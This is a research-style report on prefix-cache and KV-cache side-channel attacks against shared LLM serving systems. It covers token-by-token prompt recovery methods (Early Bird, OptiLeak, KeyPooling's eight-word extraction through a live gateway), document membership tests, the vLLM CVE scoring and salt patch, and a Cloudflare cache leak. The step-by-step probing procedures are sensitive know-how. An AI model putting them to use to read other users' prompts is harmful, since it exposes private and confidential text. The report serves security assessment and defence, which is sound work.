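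In real text, some tokens are easier to predict than others. In a stock phrase, a language model's first guess may be right for several tokens in a row, so the attacker can guess them together. This probably explains why recovery fell fairly gradually in the simulation by Song and colleagues, to 81.0 percent with units of two tokens, 67.5 percent with three and 49.0 percent with four.

A provider can also round the cached-token count it reports, even if the cache itself matches single tokens. Sun and colleagues work out when a correct guess still shows. If the count is rounded down to a multiple of $g$ and the attacker has confirmed $L$ tokens, the next boundary is

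$$\Delta = g - (L \bmod g)$$

tokens away. A correct token followed by $s$ tokens that he already knows raises the count if $1 + s \geq \Delta$. With $g = 128$ and $L = 1{,}150$, the boundary is two tokens away, so he needs to know only one token after his guess. With $L = 1{,}160$, he needs to know 119. A form with a long fixed passage after the unknown field may supply them, but free text won't.

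If the attacker doesn't know any of the text after the guess, he can detect a correct token only when it lands on a boundary, which happens about once in $g$ positions. Sun and colleagues tested this on their own computers with 16 phrases of 12 words each. The words came from a public list of 2,048 that cryptocurrency wallets use for recovery phrases. At each of the 192 positions, they supplied the correct earlier words and checked whether an attacker could identify the next one. He could identify all 192 with one-token reporting, 96 or 97 with two-token steps, 48 or 49 with four-token steps, and 16 or 17 with eight-token steps. He could not complete any of the phrases with steps larger than one token.

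Reporting can vary even within one gateway. Sun and colleagues tested eleven labels for Grok models on the same gateway by changing a long prompt at three adjacent words. For one label, the count rose by one token each time. For two labels, the count changed in 128-token blocks, and four showed a one-token step only after earlier requests had warmed up the route. Results for the other four were irregular or incomplete. When they later tried to repeat the one-token result, a control failed and they stopped. An attacker would therefore have to test each route first, and the result might not last.

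### Where the guesses come from

In Early Bird, the attacker samples guesses from his language model's ranking of possible next tokens. After a token fails, he halves its probability, so he soon moves on to less likely tokens.

The first word of a message is especially hard to guess because nothing precedes it. Sun and colleagues simulated guessing on 76 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, using three tokenizers. With 3,000 probes and no known text, the attacker recovered everything up to the ninth token in 18.9 percent of cases and up to the seventeenth, about one sentence, in 11.4 percent. Knowing just the first token raised these rates to 64.5 and 51.3 percent. An attack on a coding agent would probably succeed at closer to the lower rates, because the public preamble ends before the user's first word, although the preamble does give some indication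 of what the user might ask.

Not knowing how the provider's tokenizer splits text is a smaller obstacle. In another simulation, on 16 documents, an attacker without this knowledge still found the right continuation at about 89 percent of positions when given the correct text up to that point. Knowing the tokenizer added only about two percentage points.

#### OptiLeak's trained guesser

Wang and colleagues trained a better guesser in two stages. They first fine-tuned a small model on questions from the victim's field. They then found "hard tokens", correct tokens that the model ranked far down its list of guesses. In "Patient presents skin rash", for example, it ranked "skin" 478th. In the second stage, they used direct preference optimisation to train the model to prefer each hard token over its confident but wrong first choice.

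The largest reported reduction in requests needed per token, across 12 combinations of guesser and dataset, is 12.48-fold. The table shows the average requests per token for the smallest guesser, which has 3 billion parameters.

| Target questions | Original model | After ordinary fine-tuning | After both stages | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinanceBench (financial questions) | 240.8 | 20.8 | 19.3 | 12.5 times |
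| MedQA (medical licensing exam) | 42.0 | 26.4 | 21.6 | 1.9 times |
| PubMedQA (biomedical research) | 628.5 | 220.9 | 208.7 | 3.0 times |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for between 77 and 99 percent of the reduction in requests. The second stage alone had almost no effect on two datasets and reduced requests by 9 percent on the third. The attacker's main advantage is therefore having text similar to the victim's. In the best case, Wang and colleagues trained on 400 FinanceBench questions and attacked 50 others from the same collection. They describe the wording of these questions as more consistent than that of the medical questions.

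Training the guesser on the wrong field made it need more requests than the original model. After training on financial questions, it needed 24 percent more on MedQA and 54 percent more on PubMedQA. Training on the other medical dataset cut requests by 28 percent on MedQA and 23 percent on PubMedQA. A hospital's own staff would know which field to train on, but an attacker probing a general chatbot usually wouldn't.

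The request counts also appear to leave out the filler requests used to reveal the order of answers. Wang and colleagues surround each batch of 20 candidates with 40 fillers, so even an easy token takes 60 requests. They ran the attack on a local SGLang server with no minimum length, and the targets were exam and benchmark questions rather than messages from real users.

### What a search costs

An attacker who can confirm one token at a time can search for some secrets even if they are random. A cryptocurrency wallet's recovery phrase has 12 random words that a language model can't predict, but they come from a public list. In simulations with perfect one-token feedback, Sun and colleagues recovered all 16 of their test phrases.

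They also calculated how many requests such searches would take on a live service, using the checks from their own controlled trial. For $n$ positions with $\alpha$ candidates each, the total is

$$2 + 2n(3\alpha + 4).$$

Each candidate takes three requests, two to measure the effect of the attacker's own cache entries and one to test the victim's. Each position needs four more as controls. The whole search then runs again without the victim, which doubles the total. Two more requests create the victim's entry. The times in the table assume ten requests a second.

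| Target | Possible combinations | Most guesses needed | Requests with all checks | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 random letters and digits | 2 × 10⁵⁷ | 1,984 | 12,162 | 20 minutes |
| Eight words from a list of 2,048 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 16,384 | 98,370 | 2.7 hours |
| A valid 12-word recovery phrase | 3 × 10³⁸ | 22,656 | 136,034 | 3.8 hours |

The first row assumes that every character is a separate token. Tokenizers often merge neighbouring characters, which makes the candidate lists longer.

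A real attacker would skip some of these checks, such as the repeat without the victim, which proves to other researchers that the victim's entry caused the hits. With one request per candidate, the eight-word search would take at most 16,384 requests, or 27 minutes. That is just within OpenAI's 30-minute minimum cache lifetime but far longer than Anthropic's five-minute default.

An attacker who makes fewer checks is more likely to accept a wrong word. Sun and colleagues calculate that even an error rate of one in 100,000 comparisons would give a 23 percent chance of at least one wrong choice during searches of about this size.

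Money is a smaller obstacle. Song and colleagues estimate that Early Bird's queries cost 16 cents per recovered token at the March 2025 price of OpenAI's o1, and a tenth of a cent at DeepSeek's. The eight-word search with all checks would process about 113 million input tokens, or $113 at an illustrative price of $1 per million. Rate limits and expiring cache entries are more likely to stop the search. The provider could also notice the traffic, since ordinary users rarely send thousands of different continuations of the same text. Yan and Zhang's defence counts these continuations and delays responses when there are too many.

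### What is both guessable and worth having?

Form fields are the most practical target for recovery, because the software supplies the fixed text and many fields, such as an illness, a department or a month, have few possible values. An attacker targeting a particular person has even less to guess. If an application asks for "the treatment plan for [Name] with [medical condition]", he can enter that person's name and try 200 conditions.

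If the attacker doesn't know the name either, the number of guesses depends on the cache's block size. With 1,000 possible patients and 200 conditions, a cache that matches one token at a time lets him find the name first and then the condition, in at most 1,200 guesses. If both fields share a 16-token block, he has to guess them together and may need 200,000. The wording must match exactly, so the attack works much better on prompts that software fills in from a template than on requests a doctor types herself. Song and colleagues linked names to conditions across different wordings, but they attacked a semantic cache, which matches meaning.

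The effect of granularity is clearer with account numbers. If a tokenizer splits a ten-digit number into three groups of three digits and one final digit, an attacker who can check one token at a time needs at most 3,010 guesses. If the cache only matches whole blocks and the number falls within one block, the attacker has to guess all ten digits together, which may take ten billion guesses.

An attacker doesn't have to guess any text to check whether someone has uploaded a document he already has. A long report or contract easily exceeds the minimum length. The application must turn the file into the same tokens for him as for the victim, which it normally will if both upload the same file. He learns nothing new about the contents, but knowing that the document was uploaded can be valuable. Song and colleagues give the example of a law firm whose uploads reveal to the other side that it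 is working on a merger.

Confidential templates are hard to recover, even though the attacker may have months to repeat his measurements, because a system prompt usually starts at the first token and leaves him no known text to start from. On a service that only caches prompts of at least 1,024 tokens, he would need a leaked copy of at least the first 1,024 tokens before he could recover the rest.

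#### Secrets in collections of prompts

Pennas and colleagues tried to measure how often prompts contain secrets that an attacker could recover. They used an automatic detector of personal information to flag secrets in four public datasets (Flan, UltraChat, ShareGPT and OASST1), and BERT, an older language model, to guess them. They reported recovery rates of up to 52.5 percent.

This test measured how often BERT could fill a gap in a prompt, and it didn't involve a cache. BERT normally uses the text on both sides of a gap, so the simulated attacker knew the rest of the prompt, which is realistic for a template but not for a private message. The detector also flagged the names of public figures, and a question about a famous person may reveal very little about the user. Two of the datasets, Flan and UltraChat, don't consist of users' prompts. Flan turns academic language tasks into instructions,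 and ChatGPT generated the conversations in UltraChat.

The 52.5 percent success rate is therefore a poor estimate of how many private messages an attacker could read, but it shows that simple software can often guess a missing personal detail once it has the surrounding text. With only one guess, the success rate was between 1.5 and 5.0 percent, depending on the dataset.

Pennas and colleagues also found that only 0.01 to 1.35 percent of prompts had a secret in their first cache entry, where the attacker would need to know at most a few words before it. A 1,024-token minimum would protect even these prompts, unless the attacker also knew a long stretch of the text after the secret.

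### Long messages in the user's own words

A long free-form message presents most of these difficulties at once. The attacker has to guess every word correctly and in order, so a single name or typo can stall him until the cache entry expires. With one-token feedback, he could in principle try all 152,000 tokens in a vocabulary, but at ten requests a second that would take more than four hours for one position. PROMPTPEEK's failure on the Turkish sentence shows that guessing can easily fail when the message is unexpected.

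The WildChat simulation gives a rough idea of how recovery declines with length. When the attacker knew the first token, he recovered about 80 percent of the messages that he had recovered up to the ninth token as far as the seventeenth. If he kept losing a fifth of the remaining messages every eight tokens, he would recover about 5 percent of messages up to the hundredth token and 0.3 percent up to the two-hundredth. This assumes perfect feedback and enough probes to continue. An attacker with a stronger model would do better, especially on predictable passages, but would still have trouble with names, numbers and unusual facts, which are often the details most worth stealing.

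## Has text been recovered from a deployed service?

Researchers have recovered hidden text from a live service once. In *KeyPooling*, Sun and colleagues used accounts they controlled to recover eight words through a commercial gateway by reading cached-token counts. No published experiment has recovered unknown text from a live multi-customer service by timing alone, and no public report describes anyone probing a prefix cache to spy on real customers. In 2026, a memory fault at Cloudflare leaked some customers' text from a KV cache without any probing.

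### Early Bird's survey of commercial services

In the introduction to Early Bird, Song and colleagues describe Claude, DeepSeek and Azure OpenAI as susceptible to timing attacks, and in the abstract they call the privacy risks "completely realistic". However, they recovered system prompts only from their own SGLang server, not from the commercial services they tested.

On 29 August 2024, researchers surveyed 11 commercial APIs. They sent each one a prompt of 200 to 2,000 tokens that it was unlikely to have cached, then repeated it several times. Seven services, including OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek's chat model, answered the repeats faster, typically by several hundred milliseconds. Storing the whole answer could also make repeats faster, so the researchers set a high temperature, which makes a model's wording more random, and checked that the answers differed.

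The researchers in this survey sent both the first prompt and its repeats themselves and did not target other users' prompts. A fast response therefore showed that a service cached prompts, but not that one user could reuse another's cached entries. Gu and colleagues tested Anthropic that autumn with accounts from two organisations and found no cache sharing between them. Song and colleagues did not time Azure OpenAI. They listed it because its documentation describes semantic caching, which is separate from the KV cache.

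The survey is also out of date. By late December 2024 the timing difference at OpenAI was no longer stable, although the API still reported cache hits. Groq showed no sign of caching in the survey, but a year later Fahey found that it cached prompts.

### Identifying uploaded documents on DeepSeek

Early Bird also describes an attack on a document-summarising application, which is stronger evidence because it involves separate users and a commercial provider's cache. The project's web page, *Cache Sharing in LLM serving system*, shows three demonstrations, and this is the only one that targets a provider's KV cache. Another uses OpenAI's GPT-3.5 but targets a semantic cache that the researchers installed themselves.

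The researchers built the application themselves, following DeepSeek's guidelines. It extracted the text from an uploaded PDF, sent it in a message to DeepSeek's chat model and returned a summary. All requests went through one DeepSeek account, so the victim and the attacker, both played by the researchers, shared a cache even though DeepSeek did not share caches between accounts.

The victim uploaded 100 documents from the attacker's list of 200, which were about 12,000, 18,000 or 24,000 tokens long. To find out which ones, the attacker submitted all 200 once each and counted any response that began within two seconds as a hit. To measure false positives, the victim uploaded 100 documents that were not on the list, and the attacker submitted all 200 again. The attacker's first submissions must have left the cache by then, or nearly every document would have looked like a hit. Over five rounds,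 the attack was 89 percent accurate, with a false positive rate of 5 percent.

These figures come from a test in which the victim had uploaded half the list. A real attacker would usually be looking for something rarer. If he watches 1,000 documents, the victim has uploaded ten of them, and he detects 89 percent of those uploads, he gets about nine true hits and 50 false ones. He can't check a hit by submitting the same document again, since his first attempt has cached it. But he could test a long document in two steps, submitting the first half and later the whole. The first request caches only the first half, so the second is unusually fast only if somebody else has uploaded the rest.

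Gu and colleagues found no significant timing difference on DeepSeek with 5,000-token prompts. This is compatible with the result in Early Bird, because its documents were several times longer. Response time increased with document length for uncached documents but stayed about the same for cached ones, so the longest documents were the easiest to identify.

Nobody appears to have repeated this test on a current model. But the weakness is in the application's design, and DeepSeek's separation of accounts didn't fix it. Another application built this way would probably still leak if its provider caches prompts automatically and responds measurably faster to cache hits. Timing matters more in such an application than on a gateway, because the application's users don't normally see the provider's cached-token count.

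This was a membership test, so the attacker recovered no text.

### Eight words through a live gateway

KeyPooling reports the only published case of a program using a live service's prefix cache to extract text it did not already have. Sun and colleagues ran the trial through an unmodified commercial gateway, which they do not name. The model was xAI's Grok 4 Fast (grok-4-fast-non-reasoning).

The hidden text was a sequence of eight words, each chosen from the same four: "genius", "bone", "picnic" and "kitchen". There were 4⁸, or 65,536, possible sequences, which is 16 bits of information, slightly less than a random five-digit number. Before sending any requests, the researchers logged a cryptographic commitment to the sequence so that others could later check that it hadn't been changed.

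A second account, also controlled by the researchers, played the victim. It sent a passage of about 960 words followed by the eight secret words, and the provider cached both. The attacker's program knew the passage and the four possible words, but not their sequence. It had to pick one word at a time, adding each to the known text before picking the next.

The program also had to distinguish the victim's cache entries from its own. It therefore kept a "shadow", a second passage with the same structure and token count but a different block of random words at the start. The victim never sent the shadow, so any cache entries for it came from the attacker.

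At each position, the program first made four control requests. Two checked the known text in each passage, and two added a word that was not on the list. The program would stop if this added word produced different counts in the two passages. It then made three requests for each candidate word. The first two sent the word after the shadow passage, once to store it and once to get the count for a full match. The third sent it after the victim's passage. The order of the candidate words changed at each position.

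These were the cached-token counts at the first position, where the right answer was "bone". Each request was 1,142 tokens long.

| Candidate | After the victim's passage | After the shadow passage, second request | Difference | Difference in a replay without the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| genius | 1,126 | 1,141 | −15 | −15 |
| **bone** | **1,127** | **1,141** | **−14** | **−15** |
| picnic | 1,126 | 1,141 | −15 | −15 |
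| kitchen | 1,126 | 1,141 | −15 | −15 |

The shadow count is higher because the attacker had just sent that exact request, so almost all of it matched. After the victim's passage, a wrong word ended the match at 1,126 tokens, and the right word extended it by one. The program accepted a word only if the other three words had equal counts and its count was exactly one token higher.

The attack chose correctly at all eight positions, which random guessing would do once in 65,536 attempts. The researchers then repeated the procedure with fresh passages, using the same account, route and model, but without the victim's requests. All four candidates tied, so the extra token in the first run must have come from the victim's cache entry.

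The attack used 128 requests, 16 for each position. The replay used another 128 and the victim sent two, for a total of 258. All 258 requests took about 54 seconds and used roughly 296,000 input tokens.

Most of these requests served to prove where the signal came from. At the first position, the raw counts already show the answer, since "bone" scored 1,127 and the others 1,126. An attacker who skipped the shadow and the controls could have tested all 32 candidates with one request each, which would have taken about seven seconds at the experiment's pace.

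#### How far the result extends

The program read exact counts rather than response times, and it chose from a closed list. It never had to generate candidate words, handle names or typos, or guess words that the tokenizer splits into several tokens. Sun and colleagues simulated larger searches, but only on their own computers.

The victim was also cooperative, so the attacker knew that the cache entry existed, when it had been stored and exactly what text came before the secret. Someone attacking a stranger would first have to discover these things, perhaps by sending the public opening of a coding agent's prompt and hoping that a user's private text followed it.

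Sun and colleagues ran the eight-position trial on a favourable route, after searching for a suitable one and practising with one and four positions. The trial was the first eligible run under the final rules, so they did not pick it from a series of failures, but one run can't show how often the attack would work. They separately tested this model's reporting by changing a prompt at three neighbouring words, and got cached-token counts of 161, 482 and 483. The last two show the single-token step that the attack needs. The first is over 300 tokens too low, and a reading like that during an attack would have hidden the right answer.

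Something similar happened in two other live runs, which offered eight candidates at each position. The correct word stood out at all seven positions the researchers evaluated. In each run, however, one request for a wrong word did not match the known text, perhaps because it had reached another machine, so the program abstained as its rules required.

A less cautious attacker would have accepted the word that stood out and been right. But guessing from unreliable readings can also produce errors. In a later diagnostic test, the researchers restored the correct text before each of six positions and forced the program to choose every time, and it was right at three of them.

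Sun and colleagues conclude that they found no stable production setting for extracting arbitrary text, which is a fair reading of their results. The successful run shows that token-by-token recovery can work outside laboratory servers. It is much weaker evidence that an attacker could read an ordinary private message, which would require many more correct guesses from a much longer list of candidates.

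### Has anyone done it with a clock alone?

No published work appears to have recovered unknown text by timing a live service that many customers share. Several studies have used timing to detect shared caches on such services, but the testers always had the text already.

In the clearest recent example, Fahey's attacker used response times alone to detect another account's random prompts on Fireworks, accessed through OpenRouter. Responses averaged 428 milliseconds on a cache miss and 386 milliseconds after the victim had sent a matching prompt. The 42-millisecond difference came from a match of 3,891 tokens, so each matching token saved only about 0.011 milliseconds if every probe hit the cache.

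The earlier formula for network jitter shows what this means for recovery. With a standard deviation of 5 milliseconds, an attacker would need about

$$2\left(\frac{3 \times 5}{0.011}\right)^2 \approx 3.7\ \text{million}$$

samples each of hits and misses to detect one extra token. Even for a block of 16 tokens, he would need roughly 15,000 of each. Fahey's attacker could therefore confirm a long prompt reliably over 250 trials and still have no practical way to read an unknown one.

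Response times in KeyPooling also barely distinguished cache hits from misses. Sun and colleagues retrospectively analysed 380 response times, 151 from hits and 229 from misses, and found an AUROC of 0.518, where 0.5 is chance. This was a poor test of a timing attack, because they had recorded total response time instead of time to first token and had not paired hits with misses sent at the same moment. They rightly don't use the data to support any claim about attacks.

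A practitioner's article, *KV Cache Timing Side-Channel in Multi-Tenant LLMs* (2026), provides scripts for testing a commercial provider with two accounts, but its published results come only from the author's own servers. On a rented GPU running vLLM, the server responded to the exact text of a 619-token system prompt in 76 milliseconds and to four wrong candidates in 133 to 136. One probe of each was enough to identify the right one. The test ran under light load and only checked which candidate on a list was cached, and the list already contained the complete prompt.

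Summaries of this research sometimes overstate the evidence from deployed services. Gu and colleagues reported that they could not practically extract prompts, but Fahey writes that they showed token-by-token reconstruction to be feasible across major providers. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 120 studies of the security of AI services and found that researchers evaluate attacks on production services more than twice as often as defences. But the survey classifies each study by the strongest setting it evaluated, so a study that recovers prompts on a local server and runs a simpler test on a commercial one could count as a production evaluation.

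### Leaks that affected real customers

Between 27 August and 9 September 2026, the model GLM-5.3 on Cloudflare's Workers AI service could include text from other customers' requests in its answers. *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that this affected 155 responses, all to prompts of more than 681,280 tokens.

Cloudflare ran GLM-5.3 on two groups of GPUs, one to process prompts and one to generate answers. It configured the model to accept about 1.05 million tokens, but the cache on the first group had room for only 681,280. Cloudflare knew about the mismatch and expected SGLang to reject longer prompts with an error. Instead, the mismatch triggered a bug in SGLang that exposed cache memory across requests, according to Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026). The server didn't erase this memory between requests,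 a common way to save time, so parts of it still held other customers' data.

Gadi Evron, a security researcher at Knostic, reported the problem through Cloudflare's bug bounty programme. The incident shows that a KV cache contains enough information to reproduce customers' text, but it is not evidence for timing attacks, because the model printed the text. Separate prefix caches would not necessarily have prevented the fault.

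A much larger study looked for leaks of any kind. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) describes an experiment by the security researcher HD Moore, which the firm Dragos published in November. Starting in July 2026, Moore's team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a unique fake secret, such as a password or the access key to an empty cloud account, and went to only one provider. If anyone later tried to use a secret, the team could tell which provider had received it.

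Moore used the secrets to discover that attackers had breached three providers without the providers' knowledge, and also found that resellers logged prompts. Neither finding involves cache probing, and the experiment would have been unlikely to detect it. Each secret appeared in only one prompt, so it would not have stayed in a cache for long. Someone who only tests whether a known document is in the cache would also go undetected, because they never use a stolen password.

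### Why the lack of known attacks is weak evidence

The victim of a cache probe has almost no way to notice it. The attacker doesn't log in to her account, change her data or interrupt her requests. At most, she might see an unexpected discount if the attacker happened to send the same text first. The provider sees a paying customer send a valid request and get a normal answer, and a membership test may take only one such request.

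Token-by-token recovery leaves a clearer trace because the attacker sends many different continuations of the same text, which Yan and Zhang's defence counts. Providers could search their logs for this pattern, but none appears to have published the results of doing so.

Even a provider that looked could miss some attacks. Thousands of people using the same coding agent send prompts that start the same way and then differ, so an attacker's guesses at a user's first words would look like normal traffic. *KV Cache Timing Side-Channel in Multi-Tenant LLMs* warns that an attacker can also spread his probes over several accounts and a longer period. And if he uses a gateway, the provider may see his requests and the victim's as traffic from one customer.

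The stolen text doesn't show how the attacker got it either. People often obtain system prompts by persuading a chatbot to repeat them. If a company's system prompt appeared online, most observers would assume it had leaked that way and would have little reason to investigate the cache.

The lack of public reports is compatible with a modest number of successful attacks. If there had been 30, for example, and each had a 2 percent chance that someone would detect it and report it publicly, the chance of no public report would be 0.98³⁰, or about 55 percent. Widespread recovery of private messages is less likely to have gone unreported, because it would require a great deal of repetitive traffic and give providers many chances to notice.

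There may also be few attacks to find, because criminals who want prompts have easier sources. Song and colleagues have published their code, so the method is available to anyone, but it has to guess a prompt one word at a time. Logs from a breached provider or a reseller contain complete conversations, often with the customer's identity attached.

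## How have vendors and researchers rated the risk, and are the ratings sound?

The clearest official rating is for prefix-cache timing in vLLM, which scored 2.6 out of 10, or Low. That score is about right for the risk of an attacker reading someone else's prompt, but somewhat too low for membership tests. Researchers who study the attacks describe them in much stronger terms than the score suggests, and vendors' responses have ranged from fixes to silence.

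### The vLLM advisory

In May 2025, the vLLM project published an advisory about the difference in response time between cache hits and misses. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists the flaw as CVE-2025-46570, under the title *vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching Vulnerable to Potential Timing Side-Channel* (MITRE, 2025). The flaw's severity score follows the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), in which anything below 4.0 is Low.

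Several databases repeat the 2.6 score, which makes it look better supported than it is. OSV's *CVE-2025-46570* (2025) imports the score from the catalogue, and CERT.dk (2025) copies the advisory. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-46570* has the same entry on every line and marks its own score as preliminary.

CVSS turns a list of entries into a score with a fixed formula. For a flaw that exposes information within one system, but doesn't let the attacker change data or disrupt the service, the formula is

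$$\text{score} = 6.42\,C + 8.22 \times V \times A \times P \times U,$$

rounded up to one decimal place. $C$ stands for the loss of confidentiality, $V$ for how the attacker reaches the system, $A$ for the complexity of the attack, $P$ for the privileges it requires and $U$ for whether another person has to take part. The published entries give

$$6.42 \times 0.22 + 8.22 \times 0.85 \times 0.44 \times 0.62 \times 0.62 \approx 2.59.$$

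The entries for network access and low privileges are correct, because the attacker sends ordinary requests over a network and needs only a user's account. Almost anyone can get an account on a public service, whereas only people inside a company can get one on its internal server.

CVSS rates complexity as high when success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. This fits prompt recovery, because the attacker doesn't control routing, eviction or other users' traffic. It fits a membership test less well, especially on a single vLLM server with one cache, where one probe may be enough. Cybersecurity Help's *Information Exposure Through Timing Discrepancy in vLLM* (2026) uses the newer CVSS 4.0, which records deployment conditions separately, and rates complexity as low with such conditions present. This describes the attack better, because the attacker needs a server that shares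 its cache but doesn't have to get past any defence.

The user interaction value is the hardest to defend. "Required" normally describes attacks in which the victim has to do something like open a malicious file. It is literally true of cache probing, since the victim has to send a prompt, but she would have sent it anyway. Cybersecurity Help chose "active", which fits even less well because CVSS 4.0 reserves that value for people who knowingly interact with the attacker's material or override a protection.

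Whether the low confidentiality rating is sound depends on the attacker's goal. CVSS scorers are supposed to rate an outcome they are confident an attacker can achieve, and nobody could be confident of recovering free text from a vLLM server with 16-token blocks. The advisory's example, reproduced in Corgea's *Potential Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability in vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching*, describes a more modest attack in which someone on the same server guesses a victim's prompt and checks the guess by timing. But a correct guess on a clinic's form could reveal a named patient's illness, and CVSS allows a high rating when a small amount of information does serious harm.

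Changing the disputed entries has this effect:

| Entries | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 2.6 | Low |
| No user interaction | 3.1 | Low |
| No user interaction, low complexity | 4.3 | Medium |
| No user interaction, high confidentiality impact | 5.3 | Medium |
| All three changes | 6.5 | Medium |

For a membership test on a single server, a score of 4.3 is easier to justify than 2.6. No reasonable choice of entries raises the score to 7.0, where the High rating begins.

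The advisory also reports an AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.99 for an eight-token prefix. This near-perfect score is compatible with a Low rating because it comes from favourable conditions. An eight-token match produces no hit with vLLM's default 16-token blocks, so the test must have used smaller ones. It also needed very steady response times. If the times follow a normal distribution, an AUC of 0.99 requires the average times for hits and misses to differ by about 3.3 standard deviations. By the earlier estimate for an A100, eight tokens save 0.36 milliseconds on a 7-billion-parameter model and 3.6 milliseconds on a 70-billion-parameter one, so the standard deviation could be at most about 0.1 or 1.1 milliseconds, respectively. On a live vLLM server with real users, Abu Bakar measured an AUC of 0.65.

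The US cybersecurity agency CISA added its own assessment to MITRE's record 92 minutes after publication, where it remains. CISA listed no exploitation and rated the attack as not automatable, with partial technical impact. "Not automatable" is still fair, because even the program that recovered eight words through a live gateway needed researchers to find a suitable route first. Cybersecurity Help's statement that no public exploit exists is true only in a narrow sense, because Song and colleagues had published their attack code, though for SGLang.

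None of these ratings covers gateways that pool customers' credentials or attackers who read cached-token counts. The CVE's score of 2.6 applies to one engine and one signal, so gateway operators can't use it as a measure of their own risk.

### What the patch changed

The databases list vLLM 0.9.0 as fixed. The fix, pull request 17045, added an optional field called `cache_salt` to each request. The server mixes this value, $s$, into the hash of the first block:

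$$h_0 = H(s, b_0).$$

Every later hash depends on the one before it, so a different salt changes them all. Customers with different salts can't reuse each other's cache entries, even for identical prompts, but each can still reuse their own.

But if an operator installs the new version and nobody sets a salt, customers still share a cache and cache hits are as fast as before. A security scanner that checks version numbers will report this server as patched. Red Hat's page lists no mitigation that meets the company's criteria for ease of use, broad applicability and stability.

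Who chooses the value also matters. Sun and colleagues tested a similar label on gateways and found that an attacker could restore sharing by choosing the victim's label. They then had one gateway, NewAPI, compute the label from the customer's login with a secret key and overwrite any label the customer sent. With OpenAI behind the gateway, one customer read another's entry in all three trials with a forged label and in none of the three trials with the computed label.

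vLLM has a reason not to separate everyone by default, since sharing saves a great deal of work. Yan and Zhang found that defences based on isolation raised the median TTFT for ordinary users by roughly 45 percent on a 14-billion-parameter model under moderate load.

### The case for a low rating

Hardly anyone has argued in print that cache timing is a minor risk. That view appears mainly in low severity scores and unanswered vulnerability reports. The best arguments for it come from people who build attacks and defences.

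Yan and Zhang regard the risk as serious, but they point out that one probe reveals at most a few bits, and a secret worth stealing contains many more. Recovering it therefore takes many probes, which slow the attacker down and make the attack easier to notice.

Sun and colleagues put a limit on his chances. Suppose that even the likeliest continuation has a probability of at most $2^{-\eta}$, whatever came before it. An attacker who can test $B$ candidates and then make one final guess recovers that step with probability

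$$\Pr \leq \min\{1,\ (B+1)\,2^{-\eta}\}.$$

If a cache block contains 40 random bits, an attacker who makes a million tests has less than a one-in-a-million chance of guessing it. This argument is strong for passwords and access keys that fall within one block, but much weaker for ordinary writing, where some continuations are almost certain. Sun and colleagues note that the formula requires a text's minimum unpredictability, which the average doesn't provide.

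Attack researchers also acknowledge considerable limits to their work. Sun and colleagues write that they recovered eight words but did not test the method on natural language, real credentials or a stranger's text. Fahey says that his random prompts may not reflect typical cache hits in production. Yan and Zhang assume that the attacker can flush the cache directly, which OpenAI, for one, does not allow.

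Together these points justify a low rating for the theft of long, unknown prompts, but they do little to reduce the risk of membership tests. Yan and Zhang acknowledge that their defence doesn't hide everything from the first few probes of a prefix, and a membership test may need only one probe.

### The case for alarm

Song and colleagues call the risks "completely realistic", which fits their identification of uploaded documents through DeepSeek, but not the theft of system prompts. Yan and Zhang call the risk "especially acute" on shared services because medical questions, legal facts and company documents may sit in the same cache. The presence of such data is a reason to expect serious harm if an attack succeeds, but it doesn't make success more likely.

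Sun and colleagues make a better argument that doesn't depend on how often attacks succeed today. They treat routing, rate limits and the cost of probes as conditions an attack has to meet, "not security controls". By their standard, a service separates two customers only if nothing one can observe depends on the other's private cache history. They count an obstacle as protection only if the operator enforces it for that purpose.

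The distinction matters because engineers change routing and cache lifetimes to save money. OpenAI's move to a 30-minute minimum lifetime gave attackers more time, although nothing suggests it was meant as a security decision. Rate limits can also be weaker than they look. Anthropic doesn't count tokens read from the cache towards a customer's input-token limit, so a long probe that mostly matches cached text uses little of that limit. A limit on the number of requests would still slow the attacker down.

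This is sound advice for designing a service, but it doesn't measure present danger. An accidental obstacle protects customers while it lasts. If random routing makes an attack need 40 times as many requests, fewer people will attempt it, whatever the operator's reason for routing that way.

Whether vendors can reasonably leave the problem alone also depends on the cost of fixing it. Sun and colleagues replayed 5,713 requests from real ChatGPT conversations, each preceded by a coding agent's public instructions. Giving every customer a separate cache multiplied the modelled cost by 2.29 to 3.14. Sharing only the public instructions, and separating customers from the first private token onwards, raised it by 1.7 to 2.5 percent. These figures come from simulations that use representative prices and assume operators can tell exactly where the public text ends. If they are roughly right, the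 expense of complete separation is a weak reason for doing nothing, because sharing only the public instructions adds little cost.

### What happened when researchers reported the problem

Song and colleagues notified the developers of SGLang and GPTCache, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in September 2024. The only positive response they describe came from the SGLang team, which said that two groups had reported the issue within the same week. Song and colleagues raised the issue at an SGLang development meeting and began working with the team on a solution. By August 2026, according to Sun and colleagues, both SGLang and vLLM had a mechanism for separating cache entries, but gateways still had to use it.

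The model providers reacted more strongly to Gu and colleagues, who could show that strangers shared a cache. Providers that stopped sharing caches between organisations gave up some of the savings from caching, which suggests they took the problem more seriously than a score of 2.6 implies.

OpenRouter acknowledged Fahey's report and then stopped replying, and customers could still read one another's cache entries the following summer. The company may consider the risk small, but it could just as easily be that nobody there took responsibility for the problem, so its silence is weak evidence for the sceptical view.

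### A leak that needed no guessing

In 2026, a more severe cache failure at Cloudflare put other customers' text into 155 responses. Cornelißen explains that SGLang rejected prompts that were too long for the cache, but replaced each one with a one-token placeholder and let the request continue. The GPUs that processed prompts then filled only one page of cache memory, while the GPUs that wrote answers read every page reserved for the original prompt. The remaining pages still held data from other people's requests.

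The recipient got a fluent answer and no error message. Before launch, Cloudflare had tested the model's speed and status codes but not the content of its answers. Baba Aissa (2026), in *Chez Cloudflare, un modèle d’IA a renvoyé à certains clients le contenu*, dates the researcher's warning to 8 September. Cloudflare fixed the fault the next day and found no sign that anyone had exploited it deliberately.

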